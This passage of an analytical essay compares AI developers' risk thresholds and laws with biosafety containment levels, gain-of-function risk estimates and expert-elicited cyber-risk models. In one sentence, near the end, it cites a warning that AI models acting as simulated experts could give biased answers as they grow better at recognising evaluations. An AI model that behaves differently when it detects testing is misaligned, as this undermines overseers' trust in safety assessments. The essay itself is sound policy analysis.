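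The standard thus specifies the claim and the people it covers, much like the top-level claim of a safety case, but not what makes an argument strong. "Significantly more likely" is also open to dispute, because the same increase can look large in relative terms and small in absolute terms. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's median estimate of epidemic risk rose from 0.3% to 0.4% per year given capable AI with strong safeguards, which is an increase of a third, or a tenth of a percentage point. For Anthropic's own models, the chief executive and another company officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic recognises that developers will judge such arguments differently, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which are good enough.

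Critics objected most to the loss of the commitment to pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a response to the change, complains that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post says this impression came from Anthropic's employees, who had described the policy in almost every conversation as an explicit commitment.

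Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering anything in return, and they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They nevertheless came to see the change more favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer an open admission to a promise that the company would break or avoid through a footnote.

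Anthropic's old promise was hard for outsiders to check, because nobody could measure whether a risk was "acceptable". But if Anthropic had announced that a model had crossed a threshold and then released it without the listed safeguards, everyone could have seen that it had broken its promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic can acknowledge a high risk, explain why it is going ahead, and still comply.

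### A threshold with numbers in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is now much more specific than its threshold for weapons, but it used to be vague too. In version 2.2, the threshold was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...". In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do this, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

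The current version has two tests, and meeting either is enough. The first is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is whether AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the earlier pace. The second test also requires that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

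Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If progress normally multiplies effective compute by *g* each year, the threshold is therefore *g*², not 2*g*. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so *g* is 9 and the threshold is 81. If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* in a year, the acceleration is

ln *G* / ln *g*.

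In this example, a 76-fold increase would be an acceleration of about 1.97, just short of the threshold.

The disputed estimates are close to that figure. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration below 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In its review of the report's section on automated research, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July. In a broader assessment published alongside that review, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That range includes 2, so it doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed. Cotra (2026),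 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same evidence that it had been.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible, since the assessment covers a single model and the investor statement covers the direction of the company's research. He also defends relying on expectations, arguing that by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

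The numbers narrowed the disagreement considerably, to whether a quantity was slightly above or below 2. Specialists could also identify data that would help settle it, which nobody can do for a threshold worded as "significantly help". However, the numerical threshold depends on the pace of progress without AI assistance, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic also clarified the definition in April 2026 to rule out a reading based on researchers' productivity, and revised it again in July to exclude cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

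Crossing the threshold also requires less of Anthropic than it once did. Under version 2.2, dramatic acceleration would have required at least security against states. The current company plan consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems search for signs of trouble, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and better internal attempts to break the safeguards. The lighter requirements may have made it easier to declare the threshold crossed, which would fit Anthropic's argument about the old policy's incentives, but a single declaration is weak evidence.

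Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training, and Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it has paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

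An evaluator inside the company could easily check a 14-day wait, since it depends on only two dates, but nobody has shown how much the wait reduces the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in fog near a precipice, and thinks Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h.

### Marginal risk and shifting baselines

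The argument that competitors would go ahead anyway relies on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to the existing baseline. Each release raises that baseline, so a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Total risk can also be high when each company's marginal risk is zero.

Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 if either or both are available, and one in 10,000 if neither is. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk while the other remains available, but withdrawing both would reduce it by 90%. A regulator who checked each company's marginal risk separately would therefore find that neither model adds any.

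The reply is that a company controls only its own models. If its competitor will stay on the market anyway, withdrawing has no safety benefit and deprives people of a useful product. Anthropic adds that a company at the frontier can study the risks and influence its competitors and governments. The reply is sound as long as the risk from competitors' models is unavoidable, but a company's own release can encourage competitors to release more capable models, in which case each company helps create the baseline risk that the other uses to justify its releases.

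Anthropic has tried to make the marginal-risk argument harder to misuse. It must acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

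Anthropic also makes two promises for cases where competition gives it less reason to proceed. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures or delay. Both promises depend on evidence about other companies that Anthropic expects it will often lack.

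Earlier frameworks had such clauses too. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version extended this exception to cases where any developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

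Shifting baselines affect the thresholds less than the decisions that follow. OpenAI compares its models' biological and chemical assistance with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A model can't fall below such a threshold merely because competitors have released similar models. Companies use a moving baseline only afterwards, when they decide what crossing the threshold obliges them to do.

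### What the law adds

The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed acceptance criteria of any current legal instrument. Under Commitment 4, a signatory defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based at least partly on model capabilities, and explains how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the signatory must include a safety margin. It may proceed with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

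The Code also requires signatories to model how each risk could lead to harm and to estimate its probability and severity, evidence that most company frameworks leave out. The estimate may be a number, a score or a verbal judgement, so a company can comply without giving a figure that an outsider could compare with a limit. The company also chooses the tiers. But the tiers have to be "measurable", and it is hard to see how "significantly help" would meet that requirement without a test and a pass mark.

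The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let the Commission challenge a developer's claim that a risk is acceptable, and no other outsider in Europe has comparable powers. The Commission has not published a maximum probability of catastrophe that companies must stay below.

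California's Senate Bill 53 lets developers set their own limits. Large developers must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, and they must follow it. Williams and Freund add that the law requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. The state can penalise a company for breaking its framework, but not for writing one that permits too much. This gives companies a reason to keep the promises in their frameworks cautious and general.

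Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a legal compliance framework separate from their main safety policy. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and OpenAI warns that its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, may define catastrophic risk differently. A regulator therefore may not be able to enforce a strict threshold that appears in one of the main policies.

New York came closer to setting a limit. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have applied that standard, although it specified no probability. The amended act omits the prohibition and, like California's law, relies on developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks.

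Congress had not passed a comparable law by December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the regulator this blocking power without setting binding safety standards for developers to meet in advance.
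- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

All three would give an outsider a veto, which California's law doesn't. None of these provisions specifies how probable a catastrophe has to be before a model counts as dangerous, so the regulator would have to decide that, in published rules or case by case.

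In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines federal legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to slow the whole frontier. Anthropic had earlier circulated a confidential draft bill that was more specific about severity. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Those thresholds are close to California's and also include no probability, so a judge would have to decide how likely the harm must be before the government may block a model.

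## Biosafety levels and disputed estimates of laboratory escape

Anthropic modelled its first capability thresholds on biosafety levels, the four grades of containment for laboratories that handle microbes. A biosafety level specifies what a laboratory must have before it works with a pathogen, but sets no limit on the probability of an escape. When governments and critics asked for that probability, analysts' estimates differed by factors of a thousand to several million.

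### From a pathogen to a containment level

Biosafety specialists traditionally first place a biological agent in one of four risk groups, according to how severe a disease it causes, how easily it spreads and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. The laboratory then assesses its planned work, because the same agent is more dangerous in some procedures than in others. Together, the risk group and this assessment determine the containment level, which sets the equipment, building features and working practices.

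| Level | Typical agents | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill | Basic hygiene and training |
| 2 | Agents of moderately serious disease, often treatable | Restricted access, and ventilated safety cabinets for work that could put the agent into the air |
| 3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Controlled entry, and air that flows into the laboratory rather than out |
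| 4 | Agents of often fatal disease with no reliable treatment | An isolated zone, filtered air, and full-body suits or sealed cabinets |

Biosafety levels are surrogate criteria. They restrict the conditions under which people may work, in the expectation that this will make infections and escapes rare enough.

### What an inspector can check

An inspector can measure the direction of airflow, have the filters tested for leaks, and examine training records and safety cabinet certificates. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) distinguishes verification, which confirms that an item meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that the requirements are adequate for the intended outcome.

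Inspectors mostly verify that required measures are in place. Laboratories can validate single measures, for instance by counting the microbes that survive disinfection. Validating a whole containment level against a limit on pandemics would require a far longer record of escapes than anyone has.

The behaviour of staff is also hard to inspect. WHO cites a review that found human factors, rather than faulty engineering, caused most recent laboratory infections. Workers did not wear protective equipment, injured themselves with needles or ignored risk assessments. WHO's manual concludes that a well-engineered laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker". A training record shows that someone attended a course, but not whether they will report a needle injury that might put them in quarantine for two weeks.

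### The move from fixed levels to residual risk

Earlier editions of WHO's laboratory biosafety manual classified agents by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. Many readers took this to mean that a group 3 agent always needs a level 3 laboratory. In the 2020 edition, WHO calls that a misconception, because the risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff.

Under the new approach, a laboratory first estimates the initial risk of the work, before any precautions. If that risk is unacceptable, the laboratory adds control measures and estimates the residual risk, repeating these steps until the risk is acceptable, or abandons the work. Most laboratories need to meet only a set of core requirements. Riskier work requires "heightened" measures, and a very small amount requires maximum containment.

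The manual illustrates the estimate with a matrix that uses words without assigning numbers to them. An incident with severe consequences counts as a medium risk if it is "unlikely", a high risk if "possible" and a very high risk if "likely". WHO describes the matrix as simplified and wants professional judgement to remain part of the process. For work with eradicated pathogens, for instance, WHO gives more weight to the severity of a release than to its likelihood.

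Beyond what national law requires, each organisation sets its own level of acceptable risk in proportion to its situation and resources. WHO warns laboratories not to raise that level just to avoid paying for precautions. It also expects control measures to vary considerably between laboratories.

This probably leads to better decisions where a rigid list would require expensive equipment for low-risk work. It also makes those decisions harder for outsiders to check, since two reviewers of a risk assessment may disagree about whether "unlikely" was the right word, while inspectors working from a list of level 3 requirements should reach much the same verdict. Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it replaced lists of safeguards with a call for a "strong argument".

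### How Lipsitch and Fouchier got such different numbers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam produced a strain of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to model flu in humans. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" work said it would help the world prepare for a natural pandemic, while critics feared that an infected worker might start a pandemic.

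Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied two probabilities. American records suggested about a 0.2% chance per year that someone in a level 3 laboratory would catch the agent under study. Outbreak models suggested a 5% to 60% chance that one such infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread globally. That gives

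0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012,

or between one in 10,000 and about one in 1,000 per laboratory-year.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, concluded that his research would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 3 million.

Most of the gap between the estimates comes from which laboratories are treated as comparable. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of many laboratories working with various pathogens. Fouchier argued that this record didn't represent his own laboratory, which had stricter containment, experienced and vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He lowered his estimates of both the chance that a worker becomes infected and the chance that the infection spreads to account for these precautions.

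He had a point, because an average over many laboratories overstates the risk at the best of them. But large reductions in risk can safely be multiplied together only if the precautions fail independently, and several of his depend on the worker noticing and reporting the exposure. If one exposure in 1,000 goes unreported, drugs and quarantine that begin with a report can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 1,000, however well they work.

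Outsiders can check some of these inputs. By the 3/*p* rule, about 1,500 laboratory-years without an infection would be evidence against the 0.2% figure, and American laboratories together could accumulate that many in a few years. A single laboratory would need 1,500 years, so Fouchier has to support his claim to be much safer than average with argument rather than an infection record.

Part of the critics' case doesn't depend on the exact probability. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, appeal to the Nuremberg Code, the post-war rules for experiments on people. They read it as allowing an experiment that endangers life only if the benefits sufficiently offset the risks and no safer method could provide them. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the debate, says Lipsitch and his co-authors want to judge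 such studies by their extra benefits over safer alternatives. If a safer study would yield the same knowledge, a funder can reject the dangerous one without deciding whether its risk is one in 1,000 or one in a billion. The funder still needs to know how much each study would teach, which virologists also dispute.

### Two assessments of one laboratory in Kansas

The risk from the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, was easier to analyse because analysts knew the building, the site and the main pathogen of concern. That pathogen, foot-and-mouth disease virus, could devastate American livestock farming. The US government planned the facility to replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, New York. Congress required a risk assessment and withheld construction money until the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had reviewed it.

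The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) compares two estimates of the risk over the facility's 50-year life. The data and methods of the 2010 assessment implied a 70% chance of an escape causing an outbreak, while the revised assessment of 2012 put the chance of a release at 0.11%.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An outbreak, from the two riskiest scenarios | A release, from any of 142 events |
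| Chance over 50 years | 70% | 0.11% |
| Equivalent yearly chance | About 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Most likely cause | Contaminated objects, and workers without respiratory protection | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The yearly figures differ by a factor of about 1,100. The gap is harder to explain because one figure measures releases and the other measures outbreaks, and a release doesn't always lead to an outbreak. More detailed building plans may account for part of the reduction.

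The Council's reviewers rejected both assessments. In 2010 they found that the first, despite its high estimate, might have understated the risk because of flawed methods and assumptions. They considered the second much better but still "technically inadequate in critical respects".

The second assessment understated the risk from operational failures and overstated the risk from earthquakes. Its analysts rated natural hazards about 20 times more likely to cause a release than operational failures. If those two groups make up the total, staff mistakes and faulty equipment would cause a release only about once in a million years. The reviewers found little justification for assuming that the laboratory's staff would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled people elsewhere. They also objected that the analysts had ignored ways in which failures depend on one another. For earthquakes,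 the analysts had used a type of shaking that mainly affects taller buildings, which raised the estimated hazard perhaps 20-fold, and had not accounted for the structure's strength.

The reviewers also warned that if an analyst sets several inputs ten times too low, their product can be thousands of times too low. The revised assessment described its values as conservative. In many places the reviewers couldn't reproduce its results because it presented the data and methods unevenly.

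The reviewers were much less critical of the building's design than of the risk assessment. The plans were only 65% complete but appeared sound and in line with international standards, and the reviewers stressed that a bad risk assessment doesn't imply a bad design. Experts could evaluate the barriers but couldn't confirm the probability of an escape.

They still considered risk analysis mature enough to estimate the probability and called their expectations "customary and attainable", but they acknowledged that there were too few comparable facilities to test the results. The assessments also excluded terrorism and other malicious acts.

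### The Gryphon analysis and relative risk

In October 2014, the American government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, according to the minutes of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB 2016). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of the research.

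Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented the eight-month study to the board. His team analysed accidents quantitatively and deliberate misuse only semi-quantitatively. They estimated how much the risk would change if a laboratory worked with a modified strain instead of the natural one.

A comparison avoids some of the inputs that divided Lipsitch and Fouchier. Suppose that *e* is the yearly chance that a worker becomes infected, and *s* is the chance that the infection starts a pandemic. If the same people handle both strains in the same building, the relative risk is

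(*e* × *s*_modified) / (*e* × *s*_natural) = *s*_modified / *s*_natural.

The infection rate cancels out, so the analyst doesn't need to know it. It doesn't cancel out if staff handle the modified strain more carefully, or if the modification makes the strain more infectious to them.

A relative risk can't show whether either risk is acceptable, though. If a modified strain is five times as dangerous as the natural one, the research adds 4 in a million per year to a baseline of 1 in a million, but 4 in 1,000 to a baseline of 1 in 1,000. Outsiders likewise can't judge whether the risk from an AI system is acceptable if its developer reports only marginal risk.

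According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon's report also suggested an absolute probability of 0.002% to 0.1% a year that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. That is between one in 50,000 and one in 1,000, so a regulator with a limit of one in 10,000 could not tell whether the research met it. The paper doubles the estimate to include deliberate misuse and quadruples the result to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%.

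Few people could check the analysis. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) complained that critics had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, and he covered only the chapter on accidents. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), two members of the Gryphon team, later called for more basic research on laboratory safety.

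### American rules up to late 2026

Policymakers never turned these estimates into a numerical limit. One earlier official condition for funding such work, listed in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, was that biosafety risks "can be sufficiently mitigated and managed". In December 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework for pathogens that were "likely highly transmissible", likely capable of uncontrolled spread and likely to cause serious disease. Outsiders couldn't see how reviewers applied these terms. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* notes that the department approved new experiments without telling the public or describing how it had decided.

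*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, replaced a 2024 policy and earlier guidance, including the 2017 White House guidance on which the department had based its framework. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined by seven outcomes such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. To meet the definition, the research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". If a project might meet this definition, an independent board reviews it before any agency may fund it.

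The policy defines "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the view of relevant experts, and excludes outcomes that are possible but "highly unlikely". This sets a probability threshold but doesn't give a number. Many scientists would call a one in 1,000 chance highly unlikely, but that chance is not trivial for a virus that could kill millions.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation think the vague wording could complicate the rules. Lipsitch, one of these supporters, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make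 it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

The policy gives outsiders more to check than a definition. Lead researchers must state in writing whether their project meets the definition. The board may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year and must report publicly on its recommendations. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years if an answer is false. Auditors can detect someone who hides an obviously dangerous experiment, but they have no agreed figure for judging a borderline one.

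The government set these deadlines for putting the policy into practice:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | Agencies set up the independent review board |
| 17 November 2026 | Agencies issue guidance to research institutions |
| 16 January 2027 | Institutions set up their own review committees |

Meanwhile, the projects the government suspended in 2025 remained on hold. 虎嗅网 put their number at 40 in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, the pause would last until NIH had set its own requirements.

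NIH is also revising its general biosafety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them from genetic engineering to all biohazards, and the comment period ended on 19 October. The draft that NIH (2026) summarises would require institutions to report every incident at levels 3 and 4, including possible exposures, and to post all incident reports on a public website. Outsiders currently have to use freedom-of-information law to request the reports that NIH receives. The change would help independent analysts estimate how often workers are exposed, the kind of input the Lipsitch and Fouchier estimates depend on. Analysts would need to compare the reports with other evidence, because a rise could reflect more honest reporting as well as more exposures.

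### When the agent is new

Containment levels work best for an agent that doctors already know. Specialists can place it in a risk group because they have seen how it spreads, how many patients die and which drugs help. When a laboratory receives a sample from an unexplained outbreak, WHO recommends treating it as potentially infectious and asking for death rates, the suspected route of transmission and the patient's medical data.

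When researchers have just modified a virus, there are no patients to study, so they have to predict its properties from those of the parent strain. The prediction is least reliable for the property they changed. An AI developer faces much the same problem before testing a new model.

Biologists have an advantage over AI developers because many of their barriers work even when nobody knows what the agent does. A filter that traps airborne particles will trap those that carry a new virus, so engineers can test it with harmless particles. A laboratory that is unsure about an agent can choose biosafety level 4 and have good reason to trust the equipment, though not necessarily the staff. The filters around an AI model, by contrast, have to recognise dangerous content, so they may miss requests that depend on a new ability.

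Laboratories also try to keep pathogens inside, whereas AI companies want millions of people to use their models. Biosafety levels are therefore a better analogy for protecting model weights from theft than for safeguards against misuse. For a model intended for public use, the nearest equivalent of biosafety level 4 would be not to release it.

AI developers could more easily borrow the 2026 policy's rule for surprises. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead researcher must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If a developer discovered an unexpected ability in a model, an outsider with access to the records could check whether the developer had followed such a rule. The rule would protect the public best during training and internal testing, because a developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights.

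## Risk models that link capability tests to probabilities

Biosafety levels and capability thresholds do not specify how much risk they allow. Several groups of researchers want to fix this for AI by first setting a limit on risk, then working out the capability at which a model would exceed it. Testers would still measure a capability, but anyone could look up the limit on probability that the threshold was meant to enforce.

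### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend this as the main use of risk thresholds until risk estimates improve. The derivation has four steps:

1. Set a limit on the likelihood and severity of a harm.
2. Build a risk model of the paths that lead to the harm.
3. Use the risk model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back below.
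4. Adopt that capability as the threshold at which those safeguards become necessary.

American nuclear regulators did something similar when they derived a limit on large radioactive releases from their limit on deaths. In 2024, AI companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could lead to mass harm, without asking how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues point out that this can make a threshold too strict, for instance if malicious actors can't get access to the model. If a company published its derivation, critics could also tell whether they disagreed with its estimate of the risk or with the level of risk it tolerates.

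A small example shows how the derivation works. Suppose that attackers make *N* independent attempts at some harmful act each year. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*₀ without AI and *q* with it. AI then raises the yearly chance of at least one success by

(1 − *q*₀)ᴺ − (1 − *q*)ᴺ ≈ *N*(*q* − *q*₀),

where the approximation holds for small probabilities. If *L* is the limit on this added risk, the threshold is a success rate of about

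*q*₀ + *L*/*N*.

The table uses a success rate of 0.1% without AI and a limit of one percentage point on the added yearly risk. The last column gives the smallest trial size at which the difference from 0.1% would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Attempts per year | Success rate at the threshold | Increase over 0.1% | Participants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 11-fold | About 460 |
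| 10 | 0.2% | 2-fold | About 11,500 |
| 100 | 0.11% | 1.1-fold | About 800,000 |

Two analysts who agree on the limit and on the AI model's capabilities would still set thresholds ten times apart if one expected one attempt per year and the other expected 100. Capability tests provide evidence about *q* but none about *N*, which is probably the least-known input for a rare and deliberate act. The number of attempts also determines whether anyone could test for the threshold, since a trial with 460 people in each group would be expensive but feasible, while one with 800,000 in each would not be feasible.

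AI may also attract more attackers. If its availability raised the number of attempts from 10 to 20, the added risk would be 0.99 percentage points even if the success rate stayed at 0.1%. That would use up almost the whole limit, and a test of the model's ability to help an attacker would not detect the increase.

### SaferAI's pilot study

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has published detailed attempts at the second and third steps. Its *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that researchers often build scenarios and estimate probabilities in separate projects. SaferAI tries to combine the two.

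Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, studied one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group creates malware to use against a large company. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers measured AI capability with five of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, which lists the fastest human team's time for each puzzle. The times for these five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if each puzzle were the hardest one their AI model could solve. The estimates were 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

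Much of that last range came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that making real malware is much messier than solving isolated puzzles. For a puzzle that had taken humans about four hours, the three remaining experts in Group A gave 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in Group B both gave 33%. If the limit for this step were 50%, only Group A would require safeguards for a model that could solve that puzzle.

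One member of Group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55% after the discussion, so a threshold may depend on which colleagues an expert talks to. The study was also very small. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded two who had misread it. Some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

The study did at least show where the disagreement lies. More puzzles of the same kind wouldn't resolve it, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, but an experiment on how much AI helps people make malware might.

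### Nine models of complete attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each, they calculate the expected yearly damage as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The procedure, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also sets out, has six steps:

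1. Choose a scenario, defined by the attacker, the target and the method.
2. Break the attack into stages. SaferAI takes these from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.
3. Estimate every input for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help.
4. Choose a benchmark that might indicate how AI changes each input. SaferAI used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.
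5. Ask experts what each input would be if an AI model could solve particular benchmark tasks.
6. Simulate the total. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times.

The result is a range of totals that preserves the experts' disagreements instead of averaging them away at every stage.

Collecting the estimates took a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine, who covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds.

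They compared the human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' success probabilities for individual stages were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be 0.3³, or about one thirty-seventh, of the correct value. In the actual comparison, the human and simulated experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

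Using AI models as simulated experts also introduces circularity. In the report on their expert workshop, Jackson and colleagues warn that the models supplying the estimates share the architecture of the models being assessed, and that their answers could become biased as they get better at recognising evaluations.

The AI of October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of this fall seems to come from the method. The simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrower, more symmetrical one, which lowered the average even when they expected AI to make little difference. They also sometimes predicted less help from an AI model that could solve harder tasks. Human experts made mistakes too. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline,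 apparently without taking the baseline into account.

The human experts' totals were so skewed that the mean was above the 75th percentile. A limit could therefore fall between the median and the mean, as it can with earthquake hazard, and the capability threshold would then depend on which of the two was used.

Expected damage is also the wrong quantity for a limit on catastrophes. An expected loss of $1 billion per year could come from 1,000 attacks a year that cost $1 million each, or from a one in 1,000 annual chance of losing $1 trillion. Murray and colleagues recognise that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss, and that experts find extreme losses hard to estimate intuitively. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, so the models cannot yet be used to set a threshold.

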